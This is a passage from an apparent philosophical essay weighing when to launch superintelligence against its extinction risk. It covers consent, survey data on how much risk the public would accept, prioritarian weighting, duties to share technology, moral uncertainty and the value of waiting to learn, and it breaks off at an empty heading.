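Defenders of an early launch can say that refusing to launch also means losing people whom superintelligence might have saved. The consent objection can then look one-sided, because it lets people who fear the launch veto it without giving a similar veto over refusal to people who will die without the launch.

The right not to be endangered without consent is one-sided, but so are many rights. Suppose a patient will die without a drug that a factory can make only by exposing a town to a 5% chance of a fatal explosion. The patient has a strong claim to help, but not to help that endangers the town without its agreement. If the townspeople refuse, they have not killed him. Bostrom's case differs because it is as if the townspeople were ill too and needed the same drug. They would then have a much stronger reason to agree, but the choice would still be theirs.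 Some philosophers think the right gives way when the stakes are high enough, and would let the factory go ahead if it could save enough people.

A related reply is that nobody needs to ask permission for something that improves everyone's prospects. But a longer life expectancy improves people's prospects only if they want what the model measures. Someone who wants 30 good years and a world for her children may reasonably think that a 20% risk makes her prospects worse. Even a utilitarian has a reason to ask her, because she knows better than the analyst what her life is worth to her. And even if she would have been wise to accept the offer, as the poisoned passengers would have been wise to let the driver jump, she still did not accept it.

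### What risk would the public accept?

There has been no global vote, but Australians and Americans have been surveyed. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports on a 2025 survey of 933 Australians. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) reports on interviews with 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The institute campaigns on the dangers of AI, so it has an interest in the result. The American respondents first read that superhuman AI would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", that supporters expect enormous benefits, and that critics warn of extreme risks.

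| Survey | What people answered |
|---|---|
| Noetel, Australia | Half would refuse even a 1% catastrophic risk in return for solving climate change and 20 more years of life |
| Noetel, Australia | 80% would support a ten-year delay to cut catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5% |
| Noetel, Australia | 94% expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation |
| Future of Life Institute, US | 64% want superhuman AI never, or only after confirmation that it is safe and controllable (30% say never) |
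| Future of Life Institute, US | 16% want it developed through normal business processes or as quickly as possible |
| Future of Life Institute, US | 58% call ending disease, ageing and death a good reason to build it; 66% call possible extinction a good reason not to |

The first Australian question is closest to the bargain in Bostrom's model. In the model's simplest version, twenty more years of life would justify a 33% risk, but half the respondents refused a 1% risk. This gives only some support to Häggström's guess that an average person would refuse such a risk, because the other half did not refuse. It also suggests that a 1% risk would not win the solid majority he asks for. Noetel paraphrases the question, so it is unclear whether respondents took "catastrophic" to mean that everyone dies.

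The 80% support for a delay may not be a rejection of Bostrom's reasoning, because the result of his timing formula depends on how much people expect to gain, and most Australians probably weren't thinking about living for a thousand years. Under the formula, someone who would gain 20 years can expect 57 more years if the launch happens now at a 5% risk, and 55 if it happens in ten years at 0.5%. The difference is small enough that a little concern for anyone else would favour waiting. Someone who would live to 1,400 can expect 1,330 years with an immediate launch and about 1,090 with the delay.

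The American survey gave no probability of disaster, so it doesn't show how much risk people would accept. But only a minority of respondents refused superhuman AI outright, and about a third would allow it once someone had confirmed that it was safe. When asked who should decide, respondents chose international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientific organisations ahead of the companies building the technology.

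Question wording makes a large difference. In a July survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5% of Americans disagreed that creating AI would be wrong regardless of its benefits. That sounds much more favourable, but the question was about AI in general, including the chatbots people already use.

A survey answer is also a weak form of consent. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that those about existential risk mobilised them least, while those about jobs and children mobilised them most. People can sincerely oppose a risk in a survey and still vote on other issues, which makes the elections Häggström hopes for less likely.

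Most people have not been well informed, either. In September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* described an online panic among millions of people who had just discovered that leading AI researchers put the risk of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more. If this was news to them, many people had answered earlier surveys without ever having heard how large the danger might be. In the Future of Life Institute survey, 79% of the people who knew most about current AI called possible extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those who knew least. In both groups, 55% were keen on ending disease and ageing. Better-informed voters might therefore be more cautious, although people who learn a lot about AI may differ from others to begin with.

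Developers could ask the public how much risk is acceptable without waiting for an election. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which combined a poll of 166 experts with a public consultation, participants generally agreed that several groups should help set limits for advanced AI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of zero on this point because it found no sign that the developer had consulted the public or regulators about how much risk to tolerate. The developer also hadn't stated how much risk it would tolerate, so the public had no stated level to accept or refuse.

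## Do fairness and the duty to help others favour going ahead?

Consent and the right not to be endangered count against launching a dangerous technology, or at least against launching it without asking. Other moral considerations that a simple utilitarian analysis leaves out favour launching it. Prioritarians, who give extra weight to the worse off, may want superintelligence sooner than utilitarians do, because the old, the ill and the poor could gain the most from it. If we have a duty to help people, it may also be wrong to withhold a technology that could cure them.

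### Why the worst off might want an early launch

Bostrom makes the prioritarian argument about timing. Old and sick people may well die before a safer launch, so they lose more by waiting. People whose lives are going badly lose less if the launch fails and gain more if it succeeds. With a 3% discount rate and life twice as good after launch, the break-even risk was 72%. If someone's life today is only half as good as that calculation assumes, a successful launch would make it four times as good, and their break-even risk rises to 86%.

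Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average, even though they are younger, so their youth does not make them better able to wait. The gap in life expectancy at birth between the richest and poorest countries can exceed 25 years. The gap in average remaining years among everyone now alive is much smaller, but it still exists.

This argument is separate from diminishing marginal utility. A rich man who has run out of cash and needs a taxi home may get as much out of $100 as a poor man would. A prioritarian would still rather give it to the poor man, because his life is going worse overall.

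### Ada and Ben

Suppose that Ada is 80 and can expect ten more years of life, while Ben is 30 and can expect 50. The risk of a launch killing everyone starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. Under Bostrom's timing formula, the best delay for Ada alone is about four months, and for Ben alone it is about 11 years. If they have to share a launch date, we can choose the one that maximises

w × (Ada's expected years) + v × (Ben's expected years)

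where w and v are the weights we give to each of them. A utilitarian sets both to 1.

| Weight on Ada | Weight on Ben | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.8 years | 33% |
| 2 | 1 | 2.2 years | 40% |
| 5 | 1 | 1.1 years | 44% |
| 1 | 2 | 6.0 years | 26% |

Doubling Ada's weight brings the launch forward by about a year and a half. She gains about 40 expected years and Ben loses about 56, so a utilitarian would reject the earlier launch, but a prioritarian who counts each of Ada's years twice would accept it. If Ben is worse off, giving him priority lengthens the delay instead.

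### Who is worse off?

Ada has fewer years left than Ben, but she has already lived 50 more. Bostrom rejects the idea that having lived longer weakens a person's claim. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a genetic disease that will kill each of them at 30, and a single dose of a drug that would let one of them live to 50. It seems wrong to say the 10-year-old has the stronger claim just because he is younger. Bostrom finds it more plausible to compare the total length of people's lives, which makes the two claims equal.

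By that measure Ben is worse off, since he can expect to reach 80 and Ada 90. But Bostrom thinks older people are usually worse off in rich countries, because young people there will benefit from decades of medical progress. If recent trends continue, the people with the shortest total lives will be those who are about 80 now. He admits that the answer is unclear in poor countries, where many people die in infancy. If ordinary medicine were about to produce a great breakthrough in life extension, those who died just before it arrived would be much worse off than everyone else, which would strengthen the case for hurrying.

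Economists who apply prioritarianism to deaths have reached a different conclusion. In *Fair Innings?*, Adler, Ferranna and colleagues (2021) used American data on survival and income to simulate policies that reduce the risk of death. With moderate extra weight on the worse off, income made no difference, and the young took priority because a person who dies at 30 has had a much shorter life than one who dies at 80.

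As with contractualism, the answer depends partly on whether we judge by prospects or by outcomes. *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction* (Adler, Hammitt and Treich, 2013) calls these approaches "ex ante" and "ex post". Bostrom compares people's prospects without superintelligence. But if the launch fails, Ada will have had 80 years and Ben only 30. We can instead value each whole life by the logarithm of its length, so that extra years count for less in a longer life, and then average over the ways their lives could turn out. The best delay then rises from 3.8 years to 5.2.

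So giving priority to the worse off can shorten or lengthen the delay. If we care how people's lives actually go, as most prioritarians' examples suggest we should, the early deaths of young people in a failed launch ought to weigh heavily. Bostrom's argument is stronger for young people who are seriously ill or destitute, because they are badly off by either measure.

### Is seventy years enough?

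Some people think that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but that living much longer adds little. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view. On this view, life extension loses most of its benefit, and the young have the most at stake because, unlike the old, they might never reach 70.

Counting only the years before age 70 greatly lowers the break-even risk. Suppose Ben can expect to live 37 of the 40 years between now and his seventieth birthday, and a successful launch would raise this to 39.4. His break-even risk for launching now or never is then about 6%, compared with 96% if his years after 70 counted fully. If the launch also made each year twice as good, the 6% would rise to 53%.

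Bostrom answers that the full cup view confuses old age with the problems that usually come with it. Many people over 70 are ill, lonely or in pain, and may not want more years like that. Superintelligence might restore their health and strength and let their friends live on too. It is hard to see why a healthy, happy year should be worth little just because 70 others came before it. In the study he cites of hospital patients over 80, the people who made decisions for the patients underestimated how reluctant the patients were to give up time for better health. Patients still alive a year later were willing to give up even less time.

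This is a good answer to the claim that later years have little value, but it does not refute the related "fair innings" view. On that view, a person who dies young misses a normal share of life, so she should get priority even if an old person would enjoy the extra years just as much. Bostrom points out that if people normally lived to 500, a fair innings would presumably be 500 years. But people don't normally live to 500 yet, and if a launch killed everyone today, Ben would miss much more of a normal life than Ada.

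### A claim to the benefits of technology

The duty to help others is a broader argument for technology. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that everyone in the world has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. They work at Google DeepMind, which develops such technology, though they write in their own names.

In the early 1600s, the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, invented obstetric forceps, which could save mothers and babies in difficult births. The family kept them secret for more than three generations to protect its business. In 1959, Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, invented the three-point seat belt, and the company let other manufacturers use the design without paying. The belt has since saved an estimated 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

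Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give five arguments for sharing:

- **Human rights.** People have a claim to a technology if it is necessary for securing basic rights such as health and education, or is the best feasible way to secure them. Critics may say that this duty belongs to governments. The reply is that when governments fail, it passes to whoever is most able to help. The authors accept that this claim runs out once people's basic needs are met.
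- **Beneficence.** We ought to do something extraordinarily good if we can do it at "little or minor cost" to ourselves.
- **Luck of birth.** A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is 15 times more likely to die before the age of five than one born in a rich country. That is unfair, and technology can reduce the unfairness. Someone might prefer to transfer money, but the authors answer that governments are not transferring enough.
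- **Shared knowledge.** Inventors rely on centuries of science and on other people's taxes and labour. Nozick argued that people need not pay for benefits they receive passively, but AI developers actively use public knowledge on an industrial scale. Nobody can work out exactly who contributed what, so the practical solution is to benefit everyone.
- **The world economy.** Trade rules and other global institutions shape people's lives without their agreement, often unjustly. Those who profit from the system and have the power to improve it should do so.

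The proviso about cost matters most for the argument from beneficence. Advanced AI is extremely expensive to build, so developers could say that sharing it is generous but not required. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that we should compare the cost with the good that sharing does, which could be vastly greater. They acknowledge that some philosophers think the absolute cost matters too. They also accept that inventors may take a larger share of the rewards, and reject only the claim that they may keep all the benefits.

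### A duty to build or a duty to share?

These arguments give much stronger support to a duty to share the benefits of an existing technology than to a duty to build a new one. The Chamberlens were wrong to hide the forceps they already had, but that does not mean every surgeon before them had a duty to invent forceps.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh suggest that the content of a human right can grow as technology improves, because it depends on what a minimally decent life could include at the time. If superintelligence produced a cure for ageing, people might then have a right to it. But a right that would arise only after the launch is not a reason to launch. Poor people do have urgent claims today, but we can meet many of them with existing food, medicine and schooling.

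Beneficence, the duty to help others, comes closest to a duty to build, since an invention can do good only if somebody makes it. If beneficence means always doing whatever produces the most good, it amounts to the simple utilitarian cost-benefit analysis. If it means helping when the sacrifice is small, it does not require a launch with a 20% chance of killing everyone, because that sacrifice would be large and would not fall on the developer alone. This weaker duty could still require research on a safe vaccine or a new crop.

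Gabriel and Kasirzadeh apply their claim only to technologies that we can expect to be enormously beneficial. They treat control of the risks as a separate question, and only briefly mention that developers may owe compensation to the people they endanger. We therefore cannot use their argument to decide how much risk to accept. It does affect the terms of a launch, because it rules out launching a technology that would benefit only its owners.

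### Would the worst off get the medicine?

Bostrom's prioritarian argument depends on this kind of sharing. He assumes in his calculations that everyone would live longer after a successful launch, and he sets aside the question of who would benefit most. In an online discussion of the paper, he accepted that life-extending treatments could not easily have a significant global effect if they were expensive.

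If only one person in ten received the medicine, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years instead of 1,400, and the break-even risk would still be 77%. But if the medicine all went to the richest tenth, everyone else would be risking their lives for no extra years. They might gain in other ways, such as through cheaper food, but they would not get the longer lives that produce Bostrom's high figures. Even if everyone had an equal one-in-ten chance of treatment, a 3% discount rate would reduce the break-even risk to 7%.

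The time it takes for the medicine to reach people after launch also matters, because those with the least time left most need an early launch. If it took ten years to reach Ada, she would have only a 37% chance of living to receive it. The best delay before launch would then be 4.8 years even with her years counted double, compared with 3.8 years when we counted both people equally and gave them the medicine at once.

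There are reasons to expect such delays. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh report that one person in ten lives on less than $3 a day and that two billion people have no internet access. Consumers have taken up AI quickly, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh doubt that markets alone will bring its benefits to everyone. They discuss subsidies, international partnerships and a "Windfall Trust", which would spend part of the returns from advanced AI to benefit all living people. A prioritarian who wants an early launch for the sake of the poor should want binding arrangements like these first, because promises made afterwards would depend on the goodwill of whoever controlled the technology.

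### Can helping people justify endangering them?

Even with perfect sharing, a launch differs from Volvo giving away its seat belt design. Volvo gave up royalties without making anyone less safe, but an early launch would help Ada by making Ben less safe. A duty to help usually requires us to give up some of our own money or time, and it is much harder to justify giving up somebody else's safety.

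Doctors may sometimes endanger the person they are helping. For example, they may operate on an unconscious patient who would otherwise die, because they cannot ask her and have good reason to think she would agree. We can ask Ada, and she might well accept the risk. But her agreement does not cover Ben, who would rather wait 11 years. The human rights that support Ada's claim to medicine also include Ben's right to life, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh themselves treat human rights as a limit on how people may use technology.

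If Ben's right can give way when enough is at stake, Ada's need may justify an earlier launch. Even if his right cannot give way, her need remains when we decide to wait. People who ask her to wait for Ben's safety are asking her to accept a high chance of dying before the launch, so it seems fair that they do something for her in return.

They could fund research on ordinary longevity medicine. If it doubled Ada's remaining life to 20 years, the best delay with equal weights would rise from 3.8 years to 7.1, and the risk at launch would fall from 33% to 24%, leaving both Ada and Ben better off.

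## How should conflicting moral views be weighed when the stakes are very high?

Ada's need for medicine is a reason to launch early, and Ben's right not to be endangered is a reason to wait. People who take both reasons seriously could argue that rights can be overridden when enough is at stake, which would bring them back to the utilitarian answer. They could also admit that they don't know which moral view is correct, and treat that uncertainty like uncertainty about facts.

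### The stakes-sensitivity argument

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, argue that in the most important decisions we face, the best options are those that do the most good in the far future. This is a claim about which outcomes are best. It doesn't follow that we ought to bring them about, because most people believe in moral constraints. Most also believe in personal prerogatives, which allow us to care more about our own lives and families than an impartial observer would. The two philosophers try to close the gap in three steps:

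1. If the stakes are very high, no serious constraint stands in the way and the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor, we ought to choose an option that is close to the best.
2. Our most important decisions today meet all of these conditions.
3. So in those decisions, we ought to choose an option that is close to the best.

They support the first step by pointing out that few people agree with Kant that we must not lie even to save a friend's life. Most of us also think that in wartime people may have to give up luxuries, leave their families and risk their lives. The second step relies on the enormous size of the future and on the kind of decision involved. They have in mind decisions such as where to donate money or which career to choose, and giving to one charity instead of another doesn't violate anyone's rights.

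The argument does not excuse atrocities. Greaves and MacAskill think that the most serious constraints may be absolute or nearly so, and that there is almost always another way to achieve a similar long-term good. For example, France could have become a liberal democracy without the Reign of Terror.

Applied to advanced AI, the argument strongly supports spending on safety research, which breaks no constraint and costs each taxpayer little. It supports a long delay less strongly, because Ada would probably die waiting, which is not a minor sacrifice. It does not support launching a superintelligence that has a 20% chance of killing everyone, because no constraint is more serious than a rule against endangering people's lives. To justify the launch, we would need the stronger claim that high stakes override even serious constraints.

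### How high is high enough?

In an earlier version of their paper, Greaves and MacAskill stated the principle more broadly, claiming that constraints and prerogatives tend to be insignificant when the stakes are high. Mogensen replies to that version in *Staking Our Future* by asking what "high" means. If it means high enough to make the constraints insignificant, the principle is true by definition, but we can't use it to work out when they become insignificant. If it just means that a lot of value is at stake, he thinks the principle is false.

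Anyone who says that a moral constraint can be overridden above some threshold has to say where the threshold is. Suppose we may endanger people without their consent only if the expected gain is at least k times the expected loss. In Bostrom's simplest model, a launch at a 20% risk gives each person an 80% chance of gaining 1,360 years and a 20% chance of losing 40. The expected gain is 1,088 years and the expected loss is 8, so the ratio is 136 to 1. The launch is permissible if k is 100 but not if it is 1,000. The highest permissible risk is 97% under plain cost-benefit analysis, 25% if k is 100, and about 3% if k is 1,000.

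Most people would refuse to kill one person to save five, and many would agree to do so to save a million. Those reactions put k somewhere between five and a million, which is too wide a range to decide the case. The ratio also depends on disputed inputs. A 3% discount rate lowers it from 136 to about 3, so even a k of 10 would rule out the launch.

Mogensen thinks the principle is false because of a well-known example from Scanlon. Jones is trapped under equipment at a television station and is receiving painful electric shocks. We can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match with an hour left. Many people think we ought to free him no matter how many viewers this annoys.

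Freeing Jones leads to the worse outcome if it annoys enough football fans. It would be worse for a large crowd to suffer pain slightly milder than his than for Jones to suffer alone, and worse still for a much larger crowd to suffer something slightly milder again. If we continue like this, we eventually reach a vast number of annoyed fans, whose total annoyance must be worse than Jones's pain. Mogensen accepts this and still thinks we ought to free Jones, or at least that we may. If that is right, the value at stake doesn't settle what we ought to do, however large it is.

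Greaves and MacAskill answer that ignoring small benefits would wrongly imply that many people had no duty to fight in the Second World War, since one more British soldier made only a tiny difference to any other person's prospects. Heikkinen replies that this argument works only against people who ignore small benefits altogether. On the more popular view, small benefits count, but not when weighed against something as serious as a death. For example, a person can have a duty to vote and still have to miss the election to save someone's life.

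This dispute matters less for a launch than for other long-term projects, because the harms on both sides are similar. The launch could kill Ben, and Ada could die without it. The dispute matters more if the reason to wait is the welfare of future generations. Heikkinen suggests that being brought into existence is a smaller benefit than escaping extreme poverty, so someone who gives priority to the strongest individual claims might put reducing poverty ahead of preventing extinction.

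### Hiroko's choice

Mogensen is more concerned with how our choices affect who will exist than with how to add up small benefits. If we delay AI by ten years, different couples will meet and different children will be born, so after a few generations hardly anyone alive will be someone who would have existed without the delay. Nobody in the distant future will therefore be able to say that we made them worse off.

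In Mogensen's example, Hiroko has an infection. If she conceives now, her child will be born blind, but if she waits a year, she will have a different child who can see. Mogensen assumes that blindness makes a life go less well and agrees that it would be better to wait, but he doubts that she has to. She could permissibly have the blind child if her only alternative were to have no child, and she could permissibly have no child rather than a sighted one. Given both permissions, it would be surprising if she could not also permissibly have the blind child rather than the sighted one.

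He admits that this isn't a proof. I may break a lunch date to attempt a dangerous rescue, and I may play video games instead of attempting the rescue, but I may not break the lunch date to play video games. Mogensen's explanation is that reasons can justify an act, making it permissible when it would otherwise be wrong, or they can require it. The chance to save a life at great risk to my own is a strong justification for missing lunch, but it doesn't require me to attempt the rescue.

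He suggests that the happiness of people we could create can justify creating them but can't require us to. This would explain why a couple may have a happy child even if it burdens others, but doesn't have to. If someone's life would be miserable, however, that can require us not to create them.

Suppose delaying AI by ten years would make a good long-term future more likely, but hundreds of millions of people would die who could have been saved. On this view, the happiness of future people could justify the delay but not require it. As far as those future people are concerned, a society could permissibly delay or go ahead, but it would still have a duty not to endanger people alive today.

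The best objection concerns climate change. Greaves and MacAskill point out that most of its expected damage will fall on people not yet born, and that any climate policy will change which people are born. If the welfare of such people could never create an obligation, governments would have much less of a duty to cut emissions than nearly everyone believes. Mogensen could reply that some future lives will be so bad that we must prevent them, but most of the damage will probably make good lives somewhat less good.

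His argument also has a weak step. To show that the amount at stake makes no difference, he imagines Hiroko facing the same choice repeatedly. If she may conceive without waiting once, he says, she may do so every time, and the total loss can then be as large as we like. But being permitted to do something on any one occasion doesn't always mean being permitted to do it on all of them. I may decline to give to charity on any given day, but it would be wrong never to give in my whole life.

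*In defense of stakes sensitivity* replies differently to a similar argument by the philosopher Charlotte Unruh. It argues that even a reason that creates no duty should guide good people, because they want to do more than the least they can get away with. Someone who could save a drowning stranger by pressing a button, without losing anything, would be indecent not to press it, whether or not they had a duty to. This is a good reply for personal choices, but it is less helpful to a government, which has to decide whether it may force Ada to wait, not only whether her waiting would be admirable.

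### Treating moral views like uncertain facts

Many people are unsure how much weight rights have, or whether future people's happiness can create duties. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) propose treating this uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. Each moral theory gives every option a score for choiceworthiness, which is the strength of the reasons for choosing it. We multiply each score by how likely we think the theory is to be correct, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total.

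Suppose we have 60% credence in utilitarianism, which scores a launch at +10, and 40% in a view based on rights, which scores it at −10. Both score holding back at zero. The expected choiceworthiness of launching is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = +2

so we should launch. If the rights view regards the launch as a far graver matter and scores it at −100, the total is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−100) = −34

and we should hold back, even though we still think utilitarianism is more likely to be correct. The verdict changes when the rights view's score falls below −15.

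A simpler rule is to follow the theory we think likeliest. The table compares the two rules.

| Credence in utilitarianism (launch = +10) | Rights view's score for launching | Expected choiceworthiness | Following the likeliest theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −10 | +2: launch | Launch |
| 60% | −100 | −34: hold back | Launch |
| 90% | −100 | −1: hold back | Launch |
| 40% | −5 | +1: launch | Hold back |

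A rule for combining moral theories matters only when the theories disagree. If the islanders' virus had a 5% chance of killing everyone, utilitarianism and the rights view would both forbid its release, and so would any sensible rule for combining them. At a 1% risk, utilitarianism would approve the release and the rights view would not, so the islanders would need a rule to decide.

### What is one unit worth?

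The result in the example depends on whether the score is −10 or −100, but neither theory determines which number is right. A utilitarian can measure welfare in years or in days without changing the theory, and a believer in rights can say that one violation is worse than another without saying how many years of life either is worth. The two theories' scores therefore can't be meaningfully added without a common unit. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord accept that their method needs one, and they recommend the method only where one exists.

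Some philosophers suggest that there may be a universal scale of choiceworthiness. Van de Poel (2025), in *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*, replies that even if there is one, it doesn't help us assign the numbers. Côté (2023), in *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness*, goes further and argues that expected moral choiceworthiness is undefined on very minimal definitions of a moral theory.

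One possible fix is to rescale the theories so that every theory's scores have the same spread. But if the only options are to launch or hold back, this makes the gap between them the same size under every theory, so the option favored by theories with more than half of our credence wins. Rescaling removes the problem of units by assuming that the stakes are equally high under every theory, but the main reason for using scores was to capture differences in the stakes.

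Another approach is to use each theory's ranking of the options instead of its scores. Van de Poel uses an invented example about Covid-19 to show how much the choice of method can matter. An official has 30% credence in utilitarianism, 50% in a theory of social justice and 20% in libertarianism. With made-up scores, maximising expected choiceworthiness favours a full lockdown, using rankings favours a partial one, and choosing the option with the least bad worst case favours no lockdown.

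He also thinks officials owe the public moral reasons for the risks they impose, and that a weighted sum doesn't provide them. Officials give such a reason when they say that the people at risk consented, but not when they report a total of 31. He would rather have decision-makers deliberate, considering moral uncertainty among other things, until their principles and their judgments about particular cases fit together. That would produce better explanations, but two careful officials could still reach opposite decisions about a launch.

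### Why not follow the likeliest theory?

Following the most likely theory doesn't require a common unit, and it lets officials give the public a clear reason for their decision. But it ignores how much is at stake according to the other theories. In the 60% example, it would mean launching even if the launch scored minus a million under the rights view.

It also rules out sensible compromises. In an example from *Moral Uncertainty*, Susan has a drug that she can give to a human, give to a chimpanzee, or split between them. She thinks giving it all to either one is as likely to be deeply wrong as right, while splitting it is certain to be slightly wrong. She should surely split it, but no theory she finds plausible recommends that.

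The rule's answer can also depend on how we count theories. Van de Poel describes someone with 20% credence in utilitarianism and 8% in each of ten duty-based theories. All ten oppose what utilitarianism recommends, so she is 80% confident that the recommendation is wrong, but utilitarianism is still her most likely single theory, so she would follow it under the rule. This could easily happen with a launch, because people who believe in rights disagree about consent, thresholds and compensation. Choosing the option most likely to be permissible would avoid this problem but still treat a slight wrong and a terrible one alike.

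### A moral parliament

Bostrom helped to develop another method, the moral parliament. We imagine a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to our credence in it, and the delegates bargain over what to do. If a simple majority decided, 60 utilitarians would always outvote 40 defenders of rights. One way to give the minority some influence is to hold a lottery if the delegates can't agree, with each side's chance of winning equal to its share of the seats.

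Suppose the utilitarians count only people alive today and want to launch now at a 20% risk, while the other delegates want never to launch. Using Bostrom's simplest figures, the lottery, with its 60% chance of launching, gives people an expected 0.6 × 1,120 + 0.4 × 40 = 688 years of life. The delegates could compromise by spending ten years on safety research, which lowers the risk to 7%, and then holding a public vote. If the public approved, people could expect about 1,020 years. The utilitarians should therefore accept the compromise if they think the chance of approval is above about two-thirds.

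The defenders of rights would give up a 40% chance of stopping the launch for good in exchange for a much lower risk and a public vote. Some would accept, but those who think a majority cannot consent on behalf of everyone else might prefer the lottery. If the delegates reach a deal, it changes when the launch happens and who decides, and the simple cost-benefit analysis remains one side's position in the negotiation.

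The moral parliament avoids an explicit common unit for comparing moral views, but we still have to invent the rules of bargaining. For example, if disagreement led to a ban instead of a lottery, the defenders of rights would have no reason to compromise.

### Bostrom's calculation as one component

In an online discussion of his timing paper, Bostrom said he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct. He studied it because it could be one component of a more plausible view, or one group of delegates in a moral parliament. He thinks that if ethics is complicated, it makes sense to work out the implications of each part separately.

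A critic replied that the choice of moral view had settled the answer in advance, and that any earlier generation using the same reasoning would have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. The second claim is true on Bostrom's simplest figures. They imply that a medieval king should have accepted a 3% chance of 1,400 years of life for everyone and a 97% chance of extinction, in which case we would almost certainly not be here. Bostrom answered that governments come closer to serving existing citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally.

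His defence justifies doing the calculation, but how much the result should influence us depends on how we combine moral views. Suppose we have 99% credence in the person-affecting view and 1% in the impersonal one, and are considering a ten-year delay that would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. The two views have a natural common unit, because both value a year of life for someone alive today. By Bostrom's simplest figures, present people would lose roughly 700 billion years of life from the delay. If 10¹⁷ people could live in the future for 80 years each, the delay would also save an expected 8 × 10¹⁶ years of future life. Multiplied by our 1% credence in the impersonal view, that gain is still about a thousand times the loss.

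Expected choiceworthiness would therefore favour the delay, although we are almost certain that the view recommending it is wrong. This is a moral version of the problem of fanaticism, which the method inherits from expected value, as Baker (2024) notes in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*. In a parliament, the view with 1% credence would get one delegate in a hundred. That delegate might win a shorter delay or more money for safety research, but could not impose a ten-year delay on the other ninety-nine.

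## When is it worth waiting to learn more?

One possible compromise in the moral parliament was ten years of safety research followed by a vote. In Bostrom's timing model, such a delay helps because research lowers the risk at a known rate. But people may also wait to learn how large the risk is, which can be worthwhile even if the technology gets no safer in the meantime.

### The value of keeping the choice open

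Suppose a technology is worth 100 if it is harmless and −500 if it is harmful, there is a 10% chance that it is harmful, and nobody can undo a launch. Launching now has an expected value of

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40

An analyst who compares launching now with never launching would recommend it. But suppose that waiting one period costs 10 of the benefit, and that people then learn the truth. They will launch the technology only if it is harmless, so waiting is worth

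0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 0 = 81

The delay costs an expected 9, and knowing the truth saves an expected 50. If tests detect a harm only with probability q, and people launch whenever the tests find nothing, waiting is worth

0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × (1 − q) × 500 = 31 + 50q

This is more than 40 only if q is above 18%. With worse tests than that, people should launch now.

The chance to learn also changes the break-even risk. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, launching is worthwhile up to a 16.7% chance of harm. If waiting one period would reveal whether the technology is harmful, launching immediately is best only when the chance of harm is below 2%. But waiting can make a technology worth pursuing even when the now-or-never comparison would reject it. At a 20% chance of harm, launching now is worth −20, while waiting to find out is worth 72.

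The idea that waiting can have value comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied decisions such as whether to develop a wilderness. A government that preserves a valley this year can still develop it next year, but it can't restore the wilderness once it has built there. If the government might later learn more about what the valley is worth, preserving it now has an extra value that a simple comparison of costs and benefits leaves out. Claude Henry independently described the same effect in 1974.

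This caution is consistent with maximising expected value and doesn't require any special dislike of risk. The analyst left out the option to wait and then decide. The OECD, which advises governments on economic policy, explains that analysts can reformulate the cost-benefit rule to include this option when a decision is irreversible, its effects are uncertain, and there is a chance to learn more. Someone who would wait even with nothing to learn needs a different reason, such as distrust of their own calculations.

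### Forty years of caution

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) applied this reasoning to AI in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that grows faster. The new technology may turn out to be harmful, which they call a disaster. If that happens, some of the sectors using it cannot switch back and suffer the damage permanently. The longer people go without a disaster, the less likely they think one is.

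A planner should switch a sector to the new technology once

extra output this year > yearly chance of disaster × chance of being unable to switch back × value lost in that case

The sectors with the least to lose therefore switch first. In their example, the economists assume a 20% chance that a disaster is coming. This is twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because the economists also wanted to cover lesser harms. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the technology then cannot switch back, and the damage is between one and five times a sector's output. The old technology grows by 2% a year, and the discount rate is 4%.

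Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%. The wait is long partly because people learn slowly. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is coming has fallen only from 20% to about 8%.

In the model, a better technology should, surprisingly, spread more slowly, because the damage grows with the technology's power and because fast growth makes the distant future more important, so a few years' delay loses a smaller share of the total benefit. By the model's formula, the first sectors should switch to the faster-growing technology sooner, after about nine years instead of 18, but the most dangerous sectors should wait longer.

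This paradox depends heavily on the discount rate. With growth of 3.8% and a discount rate of 4%, permanent damage counts as much as 500 years of damage at its current level. Raising the discount rate to 5% reduces that to 83 years. The formula then gives full adoption after about 32 years for the faster-growing technology and 36 for the slower one. The argument for gradual adoption still holds, but faster growth no longer calls for more delay, at least for these growth rates.

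Acemoglu and Lensman also find that private firms usually adopt a new technology too early, because they bear only part of the damage. One remedy they suggest is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until people are more confident that it is safe.

### Learning by using

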